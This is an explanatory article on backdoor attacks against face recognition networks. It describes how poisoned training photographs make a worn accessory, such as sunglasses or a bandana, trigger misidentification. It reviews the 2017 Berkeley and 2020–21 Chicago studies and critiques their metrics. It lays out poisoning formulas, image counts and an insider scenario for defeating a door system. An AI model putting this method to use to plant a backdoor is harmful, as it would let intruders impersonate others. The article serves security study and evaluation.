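# Worn accessories as backdoor triggers in face recognition

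## How face recognition works and how a backdoor in it is measured

Face recognition software identifies a person from a photograph of their face. Nearly all of it now uses neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs, so anyone who can tamper with the collection can change how the software behaves. One form of tampering plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen object or pattern, called the trigger, is in the picture. If the trigger is a worn accessory such as a pair of sunglasses, the model identifies people correctly when they aren't wearing it and outputs another person's name when they are.

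*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first backdoors in deep neural networks to 2017, and researchers tried glasses as a trigger the same year. Much of the evidence since then comes from small models that pick a name from a fixed list, such as the one Wenger, Passanati and colleagues trained on photographs of ten volunteers for *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World* (2020). Most commercial systems work differently, and how far the results apply to them depends on that difference.

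### Choosing from a list, or comparing faces

The simpler design is a classifier. Its last layer has one output for each person in the training data, a softmax function turns those outputs into probabilities that add up to one, and the system names the person with the highest probability. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier built for ten people, five from the researchers' own laboratory and five celebrities, with about forty training photographs of each. It correctly identified the person in 97.43% of the held-out photographs. Such a model is closed-set, meaning that it can choose only among the people it was trained on. Given a photograph of an eleventh person, it still outputs one of the ten names, unless the operator sets a minimum probability below which the system gives no name.

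An open-set model has no built-in list of names, and the people it has to recognise need not have been in its training data. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides such a system into a detector, which finds and crops the face, a feature extractor, and a comparator. The extractor is a neural network that turns a small image, often 112 by 112 pixels, into a list of numbers, which the Academies call a template and most researchers call an embedding. Developers train it on labelled photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, until pictures of the same person yield similar embeddings and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones.

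To add someone, the operator runs a reference photograph through the extractor and stores the resulting embedding with a name. This is enrolment, and it requires no retraining. *DiffMI* (2025), a study of how attackers can reconstruct faces from embeddings, gives that convenience as one reason why the field moved away from classifiers, and lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google among the companies whose services use embeddings. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, write the matching step as

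$$A = \{\, id : \cos(f(x),\, y_{id}) > \delta \,\}$$

where $x$ is the new photograph, $f$ the extractor, $y_{id}$ an enrolled embedding and $\delta$ the threshold. The cosine measures the angle between the two embeddings and reaches 1 when they point the same way. If no enrolled face clears the threshold, the set $A$ is empty and the system reports no match. The scores are not probabilities. Developers use their own scales, some running from 0 to 1 and at least one from 0 to 19,000, so the National Academies warn against reading a score as a "percentage match".

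The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) defines two uses of face recognition. In verification, or one-to-one matching, the system compares a new photograph with one known face, as when a phone unlocks. In identification, or one-to-many matching, it searches a database for the person in the photograph. According to the National Academies, the best algorithms of 2023 returned the right entry in 99.9% of searches through 12 million mugshots, though the photographs were taken under nearly ideal conditions.

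*Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, written by Grother, Micheals and Phillips at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the watch list as the general case. In a watch list search, the person may or may not be enrolled. Verification is the special case in which the list has only one person on it. Closed-set identification is the special case in which everyone the system sees is enrolled, so it can never wrongly accept a stranger. The ten-person classifiers perform closed-set identification.

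A system that compares faces can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts as a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Because there are two error rates, no single percentage can express accuracy, as Patrick Grother explains in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Raising the threshold for accepting a match pushes the false match rate towards zero and the false non-match rate towards one (NIST, 2019). Automated uses such as door access or aircraft boarding need a threshold, but police searches usually run without one and return a ranked list of candidates for a person to look through.

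In a ten-person classifier, a worn object that triggers a backdoor only has to make the target's probability larger than the other nine. In an open-set system, the object has to move the wearer's embedding close enough to the target's enrolled embedding that the score exceeds the threshold $\delta$, which the operator chooses.

### Transfer learning

Training a face model from scratch takes many photographs. Sharif and colleagues started from a network that had been trained on about 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 celebrities. Researchers with only a few hundred pictures of volunteers use transfer learning instead. They copy most of the layers of a trained model, add new ones at the end, and train only those on the new people. Sharif and colleagues kept the first 37 of 39 layers unchanged. Wenger and colleagues replaced the last layer of a similar network and retrained the last two, or the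 last five when they increased the number of people to as many as 500.

Leaving the early layers frozen limits what new photographs can teach. With a single new layer, the model has the form

$$F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W g(x) + b)$$

where $g$ stands for the frozen layers and training can change only $W$ and $b$. The new data can alter how much weight each feature in $g(x)$ receives. It cannot create a feature. If $g$ produces almost the same numbers for a face with an object and for the same face without it, hardly any choice of $W$ will assign the two pictures to different people, however many poisoned photographs go into the training set. Retraining a few more layers loosens the limit without removing it.

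Developers also train those early layers to discard whatever does not help tell people apart, such as lighting, expression and partial covering of the face. If an accessory fails as a trigger under transfer learning, the frozen layers may be the reason, and the same accessory might work better in a model trained from the start on poisoned data.

### How the poisoning works

In most of these experiments, the attacker can add photographs to the training set but cannot otherwise influence training. Wenger and colleagues follow the BadNets method, one of the 2017 attacks. The attacker photographs several people wearing the chosen object, labels every picture with the target's name regardless of who is in it, and adds these poisoned images to the clean ones. The model's owner then trains the model as usual, and afterwards a person activates the backdoor by putting the object on.

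Nothing in the training procedure has to change, because the poisoned pictures enter the same sum as the clean ones:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i) \; + \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network. The first sum is the clean loss over $n$ ordinary photographs $x_i$ with their correct names $y_i$. The second is the attack loss over $m$ poisoned photographs $x'_j$, all labeled with the target's name $y_t$. The function $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the label. The poison rate is $m/(n+m)$.

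Suppose a training set has 40 clean photographs of each of ten people, so $n = 400$, and an attacker adds 10 photographs of each person in sunglasses, labeled as the target, so $m = 100$. The poison rate is 100/500, or 20%. Suppose also that partway through training, the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.95 on every clean photograph and the target a probability of 0.01 on every poisoned one. The clean loss is then about 0.05 per photograph and 20 in total, while the attack loss is about 4.6 per photograph and 460 in total, so training can reduce the loss most by fitting the poisoned photographs. If the network learns to give the target a probability of 0.9 whenever sunglasses are present, and its predictions on the clean photographs don't change, the combined loss drops from about 480 to about 31. The same ten people appear in both sets, so the network can't use their faces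 alone to tell when to predict the target, but it can use the sunglasses.

The poison rate is calculated over the whole training set, so it doesn't show how concentrated the poisoned photographs are under one person's name. Guo and colleagues therefore also define the class poisoning ratio, which is the share of photographs labelled with one person's name that are poisoned. In the example, the target has 40 genuine pictures and 100 poisoned ones, so 71% of the pictures in that folder show people in sunglasses, most of them somebody else. The poison rate also depends on the size of the training set, so the same 100 pictures in a set of 2.6 million would give a rate of about 0.004%.

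### What the two scores mean

Clean accuracy is how often the model correctly identifies the person in a test image without the trigger. Attack success rate is how often it assigns a test image with the trigger to the target identity.

Attack success rate or clean accuracy alone can mislead. A broken model that outputs the target's name for every photograph has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy is only 10% on a test with equal numbers of pictures of ten people, so its owner would discard it after the first test. An untouched model can have perfect clean accuracy and no backdoor. Guo and colleagues therefore require that triggered images be classified as the target with high probability, and that the poisoned model perform about as well on clean images as a model trained without poison. A clean accuracy of 90% suggests a problem only if clean training gives a higher figure,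 such as the 100% that Wenger and colleagues obtained.

Their ten-person models also score about 10% "attack success" without a backdoor. If the test set includes pictures of the target, correctly identifying them counts as success. These pictures make up a tenth of the total, so a perfect model scores 10%. Any backdoor-free classifier, accurate or not, scores 10% when averaged over all ten possible targets, because it gives each picture exactly one of the ten names. Guo and colleagues exclude the target's own pictures from the test, which brings the baseline for an accurate model close to zero.

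Including the target's own pictures in the test set raises low success rates more than high ones. If those pictures make up a tenth of the test set and all count as successes, a reported 70% means that about 67% of the other people's pictures were identified as the target, and a reported 20% means that only about 11% were.

An attack success rate for an open-set model should be reported with the match threshold $\delta$. If the operator set $\delta$ low enough, every face would match every other, and any accessory would appear to work. The false match rate without the trigger and the false non-match rate together replace the clean accuracy reported for a classifier. The false non-match rate measures how often the system fails to recognise its own users.

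### Adversarial glasses

In impersonation, the system recognises the wearer as a particular other person. In evasion, which Sharif and colleagues call dodging, it fails to recognise the wearer correctly, no matter whom it names instead. Backdoor attacks on face recognition have usually aimed at impersonation, according to *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021).

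Both goals, and the use of glasses to reach them, are older than backdoors. The glasses in *Accessorize to a Crime* work on a model that nobody has tampered with, so they are not a backdoor trigger, though the two are easy to confuse. Sharif and colleagues assume an attacker who acts after training and knows the network's internals. They took 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer and used a computer to adjust the colours of a pair of frames, in up to 300 small steps, to raise the probability that the network assigned to the target's name across those photographs. They printed the pattern on glossy paper for about $0.22 and fixed it to real frames.

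The results varied widely between pairs of people. The classifier identified one wearer as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his pictures, and another as the actor Clive Owen in 16.13%. When the classifier also had to reach a minimum probability before giving a name, the first figure fell to 48.48% and the second to zero, which suggests how much a forced choice from ten names can inflate an attack's success rate.

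*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, places the 2016 frames at the start of a series of wearable attacks that later included hats and face masks. The pattern on the frames is specific to one wearer and one model. Chen and colleagues consider this a general drawback of adversarial patches, since each pair of attacker and victim needs its own design. However, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, report later frames that scale better.

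A shop-bought pair of sunglasses with no special pattern can serve as a backdoor trigger. In principle it works for anyone who wears them, because training has already linked the sunglasses to the target. The attacker needs access to the training data before the model is trained. Chen and colleagues consider that access unrealistic for most deployed systems, whose operators seldom give it to outsiders.

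## 2017: ordinary glasses as the trigger

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, December 2017) reported the first test of ordinary glasses as a backdoor trigger. The group, at the University of California, Berkeley, added a few dozen poisoned images to the training data of a face classifier and checked whether it then identified people wearing the glasses as the target. (The lead author, Xinyun Chen, is not the Chen of the 2024 face-matching study.) Most of their results come from photographs with glasses edited in. A smaller test used real people wearing real glasses, and its results were much less consistent.

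### What the attacker knows

Earlier that year, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, had considered an attacker who trains a model for a customer and returns it with a backdoor. Their street sign classifier classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker on it. Such an attacker can poison as much of the training data as they like and change the training procedure.

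Chen and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know the network's architecture, hasn't seen the training data, and can't interfere with training except by adding a small number of wrongly labelled photographs. In their example, a company uses face recognition in place of staff badges. Someone on the team that collects the pictures adds a few dozen images of people wearing a particular pair of glasses, all labelled as an employee who can open most of the doors, and later walks in wearing those glasses. Earlier work on poisoning had mostly assumed that the attacker controlled a large share of the data, such as 20%, which Chen and colleagues consider impractical for training sets of tens of thousands of pictures.

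To imitate an attacker who hasn't seen the training data, the researchers split their photographs into three parts with no images in common. They trained the model on one part, made poisoned images from another, and tested it on the third. All three parts come from the same collection of videos, though, so the attacker's photographs probably resemble the victim's more closely than an outsider's would.

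### Pasting glasses onto a face, and blending them in

The simplest way to make a poisoned image is to paste a picture of glasses over a face. Let $x$ be the photograph and $k$ the picture of the glasses. For each pixel position $(i,j)$, let $c_{i,j}$ be 1 where the glasses cover the face and 0 where their picture is transparent. The edited image $x'$ is then

$$x'_{i,j} = c_{i,j}\,k_{i,j} + (1 - c_{i,j})\,x_{i,j}$$

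Pixels under the glasses take the colour of the glasses, and all the others stay as they were.

Anyone looking through the training data might notice dozens of faces under one name, all in the same purple sunglasses. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried a faint version, which mixes the glasses with the skin beneath them:

$$x'_{i,j} = \alpha\,c_{i,j}\,k_{i,j} + (1 - \alpha\,c_{i,j})\,x_{i,j}$$

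They set $\alpha$ to 0.2 in the poisoned training images and to 1 in the test images, where the formula simply pastes the glasses onto the face. Suppose a black frame (brightness 0) covers a patch of skin with a brightness of 200, on a scale from 0 to 255. In the training image, the patch has a brightness of $0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 200 = 160$, which looks like a light shadow. In the test image, its brightness is 0, the same as if the person were wearing the glasses.

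Results with a different trigger, a Hello Kitty cartoon blended over the whole photograph, suggest why a network trained on the shadow might also respond to the solid object. After training on 115 poisoned images with the cartoon at a strength of 0.05, the model classified 24.20% of test images as the target when the cartoon was at 0.1, and 75.44% when it was at 0.2. The attack's success rate also rose with the strength of the test pattern in the other settings, and the models always classified the cartoon with no face behind it as the target.

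### The model and its photographs

The photographs are frames from Tel Aviv University's *YouTube Faces*, a collection of 3,425 video clips of 1,595 people. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 frames, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They used these images to train a nine-layer network called DeepID from scratch, at a resolution of only 47 by 55 pixels. Like the ten-person classifiers, it is a closed-set model, but it covers far more people. Some people had far more frames than others, so each pass through the data used 90 pictures of every person, or 115,470 in all.

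The researchers counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, and otherwise recorded the answer as "not sure". They borrowed this threshold from Sharif and colleagues, who had tuned it for a ten-person classifier and chosen 0.90 for a classifier of 143 people, so it was not tuned for a classifier of 1,283. It still makes the attacker's task harder than it would be if the most probable answer always counted. With so many people in the classifier, the target's own pictures make up less than 0.1% of the test on average and can hardly inflate the success rate.

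Without poisoning, the model identified 97.83% of the test images correctly, which probably overstates how well it recognises people. According to Tel Aviv University, 591 people in the full collection appear in only one clip. Chen and colleagues removed 312 people, so at least 279 of those who remained had a single clip, and their test pictures came from the same video as their training pictures. Recognising someone in another frame of a training video is easier than recognising them on another day. The comparison between poisoned and clean models is still fair, since both were tested on the same images.

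### Results on edited photographs

For the digital tests, Chen and colleagues took two pictures from the internet, one of black-framed reading glasses and one of purple sunglasses, and pasted the glasses, at several sizes, onto faces. With 57 poisoned images and medium-sized glasses, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time for both pairs. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 98.00%, so the model's owner would not have detected the attack with a routine accuracy test.

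The two pairs of glasses gave very different results when blended faintly into the training images. Medium purple sunglasses still passed 90% with 57 poisoned images. Large black frames reached only 7.25% with the same number, and medium black frames reached 22.13% with 115. The black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned images as the sunglasses to do equally well, but every pair and size passed 90% with 577.

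Chen and colleagues suggest that area explains the difference. With sunglasses, both the lenses and the rims cover the face, so they change more of the area around the eyes and give the network more to associate with the target's name. This explanation is plausible, but the two pairs also differ in colour, and no experiment varied area and colour separately. Area can't be decisive on its own, because the black frames did about as well as the sunglasses when the training images showed them at full strength. A thin frame seems to be enough for the network to learn from if it is clearly visible, but very little of it shows at a fifth of its strength.

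The researchers also tested reading glasses and sunglasses other than the trigger pair. They counted how often the model identified people wearing them as the target, excluding pictures of the target and dropping the 0.85 threshold so that unsure answers also counted. The rate was 0% for every pair, so the model had not learned to identify anyone in glasses as the target. How far this result extends depends on how closely these pairs resembled the trigger pair, and later studies did find accessories that set off a backdoor by accident.

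The Berkeley group also tried an attack with no accessory, using one photograph of a face as the trigger. They made five copies of it, each with random noise of up to 5 brightness levels per pixel, and labelled them as someone else. These five poisoned images were enough for 100% success in all ten repetitions, on both the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. Glasses need more poisoned images because the network has to respond to them on any face, rather than memorise a single picture.

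Two simple checks of the training data also failed to reveal the poison. Counting the pictures under each name doesn't help when the counts already vary widely without an attack. Chen and colleagues also removed the 5% of images farthest, pixel by pixel, from the average of the whole training set. The removed images, which would number 30,000 in a set of 600,000, included none of the faintly blended poison.

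*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) repeated the sunglasses attack while testing defences. The researchers trained DeepID on 1,283 people from the same collection, using 90 of the 100 images of each person for training. They poisoned the data by pasting the sunglasses onto images of 180 randomly chosen people and labelling those images as the target. The model assigned 100% of the test images with sunglasses to the target, and its clean accuracy was 97.8%. This confirms the attack in a separate group's work, although again with edited photographs. The paper gives the number of people whose images were poisoned but not the number of images, so it can't be compared directly with the figure of 57.

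### A small share of the data, a larger share of one name

Fifty-seven images out of 600,000 is 0.0095%, or about one in 10,500. That proportion makes the attack sound almost effortless, and the absolute number matters a good deal to an insider who has to slip pictures past colleagues.

All 57 poisoned images are labeled as the same person, however. The dataset's 600,000 images cover 1,283 people, an average of about 468 each. If the target has an average number of images, the poisoned ones make up $57/(468+57)$, or about 11%, of the target's folder. If training samples that folder evenly, about 10 of the 90 pictures labeled as the target in each pass show somebody else in glasses. Over 450 passes, the network trains on such pictures thousands of times.

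The figure of roughly a tenth is an estimate. Chen and colleagues chose the target at random and don't report how many images that person had. They also set aside some of the 600,000 images for testing and for making poison, so the true share was probably somewhat higher for an average target. The share would also vary widely between targets. For someone with a single clip of average length, 181 frames, 57 poisoned images would be 24% of the folder, and for someone with 1,000 frames, about 5%. Wenger and colleagues later used poison rates of 15–25%, but on a tiny dataset.

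### Five friends and two pairs of glasses

Real glasses slip, catch the light and look different from the side, whereas digitally added ones sit on the face the same way every time. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends wearing a pair of red-framed reading glasses and a pair of black sunglasses in turn, from five angles each. This gave 50 unedited photographs, some taken from so far to the side that little more than the side of the glasses is visible.

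For each pair of glasses, they left out one friend at a time, trained a model with poisoned images of the other four, and tested it on the five photographs of the friend they had left out. That person's face wasn't in the training data, so the model couldn't have learned to connect the face itself with the target.

Each model's poisoned data consisted of the 20 real photographs of the other four friends plus between 0 and 180 edited images, for a total of 20 to 200. To make the edited images, the researchers blended a picture of the same real glasses into YouTube faces. Chen and colleagues found that the faint version of the attack needed both real and edited images to succeed. They don't explain why, but the two kinds of image may complement each other. The edited images put the glasses on many different faces, but always as the same flat picture at a fifth of full strength. The real photographs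 show the glasses from several angles and in real light, but on only four people.

Those four people are also not among the 1,283, so their faces appear in the training data only under the target's name. The network could therefore fit all 20 photographs by learning that these four faces belong to the target, without learning anything about glasses. The edited images prevent this because the people in them also appear without the trigger under their own names. Real photographs may not always be necessary. Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) later set off backdoors with real objects after poisoning the data with edited images alone. They report this in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, a retitled version of their study of ten volunteers.

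The results varied widely between wearers. In the sunglasses, two of the friends, Person 2 and Person 3, reached 100% success with 40 poisoned images, 20 real and 20 edited. The other three stayed below 100% even with 200. The reading glasses did worse. Chen and colleagues report only that every wearer reached at least 20% success with 80 poisoned images. Showing the glasses at full strength in the edited images raised success and reduced the number of images needed, but not for everyone. Person 4 in the reading glasses still reached only 40% with 200 images. Wenger and colleagues call these results "mixed", which seems right.

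The reading glasses probably did worse for the same reason as the faint black frames. Their lenses are clear, so the eyes stay visible and only the rims and arms change the picture. DeepID's low resolution likely added to the problem. If the 47 pixels across the image span about 15 centimetres, each pixel covers about 3 millimetres, and a thin rim is about a pixel wide at most.

The friends wear glasses in all 50 photographs, so the test can't show what the model would have done with their bare faces. The five test photographs may share more than the glasses with the 20 real photographs in the training data, such as the camera, the lighting or the background, and the network may have learned to respond to some of these. Chen and colleagues also report 0% for wrong glasses in this test. That result would rule out this explanation if the friends had worn the wrong glasses in front of the same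 camera, but the paper's examples of wrong glasses are images meant to be pasted onto photographs.

### A model with only its last layer retrained

To see whether transfer learning from a cleanly trained model gives any protection, Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on VGG-Face, the network that Sharif and colleagues had also used. They retrained only its final layer, on the 1,283 people. Its clean accuracy was 99.56%. The medium purple sunglasses, edited into the photographs, gave these results:

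| Sunglasses in the poisoned images | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | about 90% with 57 images | 86.30% with 115 images, 93.13% with 230 |
| Blended at 0.2 | above 90% with 57 images | 85.44% with 577 images, 95.12% with 1,154 |

Fully visible sunglasses needed two to four times as many poisoned images as before, and faint ones ten to twenty times as many. One would expect roughly this if the frozen layers carry information about real sunglasses but largely discard a faint tint around the eyes. The number of images needed also depended on the pattern. On VGG-Face, the Hello Kitty cartoon needed 1,154 images to reach 92.70%, while a faint pattern of random coloured pixels over the whole photograph reached 99.86% with 11. The same random pattern had needed 115 images to reach 97.43% on DeepID.

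With the real glasses, VGG-Face was about as vulnerable as DeepID, and for some wearers more so. For Person 5 in the reading glasses, the attack success rate reached 100% with 20 poisoned images, but it stayed below 100% on DeepID even with 200. When the edited images showed the glasses at full strength, the rate for Person 4 in the reading glasses reached 80% with 40 images, compared with 40% on DeepID with 200. Chen and colleagues conclude that pretraining on clean data gives no extra protection against physical triggers. Resolution may partly explain VGG-Face's vulnerability, since its 224-by-224 input images have about 19 times as many pixels as DeepID's, which makes a thin rim much easier to detect.

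Person 5's result, the most striking in the physical tests, calls for some caution. A set of 20 poisoned images contains only the real photographs of the other four friends, without edited images to keep the model from relying on the camera or the room. Bare-faced photographs would have been most useful for checking this result.

### What a success rate of 20% means

Each friend had five test photographs per pair of glasses, so each photograph accounted for 20 percentage points of the success rate. Chen and colleagues interpret a rate of 20% as showing that, for every wearer, the backdoor works from at least one angle, and they call the threat severe.

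One success is some evidence that the backdoor works, because an untouched model would be unlikely to pick the target out of 1,283 names by chance with a probability above 0.85. But we can infer very little from it about how often the glasses would work. If the five photographs were independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 0.5% to 72%. Even if all five had succeeded, the interval would extend down to 48%.

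The photographs also aren't independent. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, advise testers to recruit as many people as possible before collecting more attempts from each, because adding people improves accuracy more than adding attempts. They also cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. The friends supplied 25 test photographs per pair of glasses, too few to produce 30 errors. The test can show that real glasses sometimes activate the backdoor on a new face, but not how often this happens for wearers in general or why Person 2 did better than Person 4.

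One success in five may be enough for an intruder, depending on the system. Sharif and colleagues tested printed frames that worked about one time in six for two wearers. They judged that this rate might be enough for a door that allows unlimited attempts, but perhaps not for a system that limits attempts, or for surveillance. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, an intruder would have a 67% chance of getting in within five tries. In the Berkeley test, however, the five photographs were taken from different angles. If the angle determines the result, a wearer who knows which angle works could get in every time, unless it is a side view and the door camera accepts only faces that look straight at it.

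## 2020 to 2021: seven kinds of object worn by ten volunteers

The physical test at Berkeley used 25 photographs for each pair of glasses. In June 2020, a group at the University of Chicago led by Emily Wenger released a much larger study, *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*, with 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. The group concluded that physical backdoors are much harder to carry out than earlier papers had implied. In 2021 they presented the study at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, under a new title and with nearly the opposite message. Wenger and colleagues now wrote that physical backdoors "can be highly successful if they are carefully configured". Both versions had the same number of volunteers and photographs.

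### The volunteers and the objects

The volunteers were six women and four men. Six were white, three Asian and one Black. The researchers photographed each of them with and without the objects, indoors and outdoors and against different backgrounds, using a Samsung Galaxy S9 phone. The volunteer wears one object in 2,670 of the pictures and none in the other 535. The university's ethics board approved the study, and all the volunteers consented in writing. Only the researchers may use the photographs.

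The 2021 version covers seven objects that anyone can buy: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a piece of white tape, a bandana, clip-on earrings and two temporary face tattoos, one outlined and one filled in. Only the sunglasses, bandana and earrings are accessories in the usual sense. Someone with white tape or coloured dots on their face might fool a camera at an unattended door, but a guard would probably notice them.

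In the first version, the researchers ranked the objects by size, realism and stealth. Yao (2020), in *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, a dissertation by one of the researchers, calls the ranking "qualitative", so it reflects judgement rather than measurement. Size was a poor guide to which objects worked. According to Yao, the large objects performed well, but so did the dots and tattoos, which are small. Among the small objects, only the earrings did badly, which the group attributed to their position at the edge of the face.

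### How the researchers trained and tested the models

Wenger and colleagues used transfer learning to adapt three networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet, all pretrained on large collections of face photographs. The VGG-Face network in the Berkeley experiments also uses the VGG16 design. ResNet50 and DenseNet are newer designs in which some connections skip layers.

The researchers kept a fifth of the clean photographs, about 107, for testing and used the other 428 or so for training. A poison rate of 25% then requires about 143 photographs of people wearing the object, all labelled as the target. The researchers picked these at random from the pictures with that object and tested the attack on the rest. If the 2,670 pictures are spread evenly over the objects, between about 150 and 240 remained for each test, depending on whether the total still includes two pairs of earrings that the 2021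 version left out.

Each volunteer served as the target in turn. With seven objects, three networks and ten targets, the main results come from 210 backdoored models.

Wenger and colleagues assume that the attacker can photograph every person in the training set wearing the object, which is more than the attacker in the Berkeley study can do. In an office of ten, the attacker would need all ten people to pose in the sunglasses, or would have to get such pictures elsewhere. The group also tested weaker attackers, who control only some of the people's pictures or paste the object in digitally.

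### Results with a quarter of the training data poisoned

The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent. Each figure is an average over the ten targets, followed by the standard deviation.

| Object | VGG16: clean | VGG16: attack | DenseNet: clean | DenseNet: attack | ResNet50: clean | ResNet50: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 100 ± 0 | 10 ± 1 | 100 ± 0 | 10 ± 1 | 99 ± 0 | 10 ± 0 |
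| Dot stickers | 98 ± 1 | 100 ± 0 | 90 ± 3 | 96 ± 4 | 90 ± 2 | 98 ± 4 |
| Sunglasses | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 99 ± 1 | 94 ± 4 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 92 ± 1 | 95 ± 2 | 90 ± 4 | 99 ± 1 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 93 ± 0 | 95 ± 2 | 90 ± 3 | 99 ± 1 |
| White tape | 98 ± 2 | 98 ± 3 | 94 ± 3 | 81 ± 8 | 97 ± 3 | 95 ± 5 |
| Bandana | 100 ± 0 | 98 ± 1 | 94 ± 3 | 98 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 99 ± 1 |
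| Earrings | 92 ± 3 | 69 ± 4 | 63 ± 5 | 85 ± 2 | 89 ± 3 | 58 ± 4 |

On VGG16, six of the seven objects worked almost perfectly as triggers and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. For comparison, the researchers also tested a common digital trigger, a small square that software adds to the picture. It worked 91% of the time on VGG16, 98% on DenseNet and 100% on ResNet50, so real sunglasses did about as well as the digital trigger.

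The group summarise their results as attack success above 90% for every object except the earrings, with negligible effect on clean accuracy. This fits VGG16 well, but on DenseNet the white tape reached only 81%, and five of the six objects the group count as successful lowered clean accuracy from 100% to between 90% and 94%. On ResNet50, the dots and both tattoos lowered it to 90%. A model with 90% accuracy misclassifies about eleven of 107 test photographs, while a clean model misclassifies at most one, so an owner who knew what accuracy to expect from clean training would have reason to investigate. Only the sunglasses kept clean accuracy at 99% or more on all three networks.

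On DenseNet, the earrings had an attack success rate of 85%, higher than the white tape's. But the model correctly identified only 63% of the people who weren't wearing earrings, which makes it too inaccurate to control entry to a building.

The earrings did seem to have some effect on this model, though. It misidentified 37% of the clean photographs. Even if it gave the target's name for all of those, and also recognised the target in all of the target's own pictures (another 10%), it would have named the target in only 47% of photographs without earrings, compared with 85% with them. The difference must come from the earrings or from something else the earring photographs have in common.

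### Whether the target's own photographs count

The models without a backdoor have a 10% attack success rate, which suggests that correctly identified pictures of the target count as successes. The description of the method also suggests this, because all ten volunteers wore every object, and the group defines attack success over "any poisoned test images" and mentions no step that removes the target's pictures.

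Leaving those pictures out would barely change the results for the objects that worked. If they make up a tenth of the test, DenseNet's 81% for the white tape would fall to 79%, while ResNet50's 58% for the earrings would fall to 53%.

One of the weaker-attacker tests avoids the problem. The group added 65 public figures to the model and chose the targets from among them, so none of the ten volunteers wearing the objects was a target. The sunglasses reached 100% and the bandana 98%, the same as in the main experiment on VGG16.

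The same overlap affects the training data. About 14 of the 143 photographs counted as poisoned probably show the target and are therefore correctly labelled. That would leave about 129 wrongly labelled photographs, or about 23% of the training set instead of 25%.

### Poor images and a new setting

Deployed cameras rarely produce pictures as good as a careful phone photograph, so Wenger and colleagues tested the models, without retraining them, on degraded images. They blurred the images, compressed them as JPEGs and added random noise, each over a wide range of strengths. The sunglasses and the bandana kept working well as triggers even when the degradation noticeably reduced clean accuracy. For some of the smaller objects, attack success and clean accuracy fell together.

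A high attack success rate on badly damaged images may not show that the model is responding to the trigger, because a network that can't make out a face may favour the name it has seen most often, whether or not the person is wearing a bandana. By the counts above, about 186 of the 571 training photographs are labelled with the target's name, including the target's own clean pictures, compared with about 43 for each other person. The share of blurred clean photographs that the model assigned to the target would show whether this happened, but the group give only overall accuracy.

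The video test comes closer to real use. Wenger and colleagues used an iPhone 11 to film volunteers from the study wearing the bandana in a setting absent from the training data. They then used software to extract still images of the faces and ran these through the model with the bandana backdoor. They report an attack success rate of 95%, close to the 98–99% on ordinary photographs.

The bandana video was shot with a different camera and in a different place from the training photographs, so familiar surroundings can't explain the 95%, though they may have helped in the Berkeley test. But the group call these "a few small experiments" and don't give the number of people filmed or the number of stills. They also report no result for the same people filmed without the bandana, which would show how well the model recognised anyone in the new setting.

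### How the verdict changed

The first version tested nine accessories: sunglasses, a bandana, dots, a sticker, two tattoos and three pairs of earrings (black, yellow and sparkly). The 2021 version has seven, because the sticker appears to have become the white tape and only one pair of earrings remains. Removing two pairs of earrings reduced the share of objects that performed poorly from a third to one in seven. This makes the attack look much more effective overall, although the earrings work no better than before.

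The two versions are easy to confuse. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) cites the 2021 version for 3,205 images of nine accessories, which is the earlier count. Its description also suggests that the set of photographs stayed the same while the list of objects shrank.

Some of the results improved. In June 2020, the group tested several objects on a set of other pretrained networks and reported averages. The dots had an attack success rate of 87% with 82% clean accuracy, and the sticker had 77% with 92%. Averaged over the three networks of 2021, the dots had 98% with 93% clean accuracy, and the white tape had 91% with 96%. The success rate for earrings barely changed, from 70–77% for the three original pairs to 71% for the one that remained. The two sets of networks differ, so the gains could have come from better training or from an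 easier set of networks.

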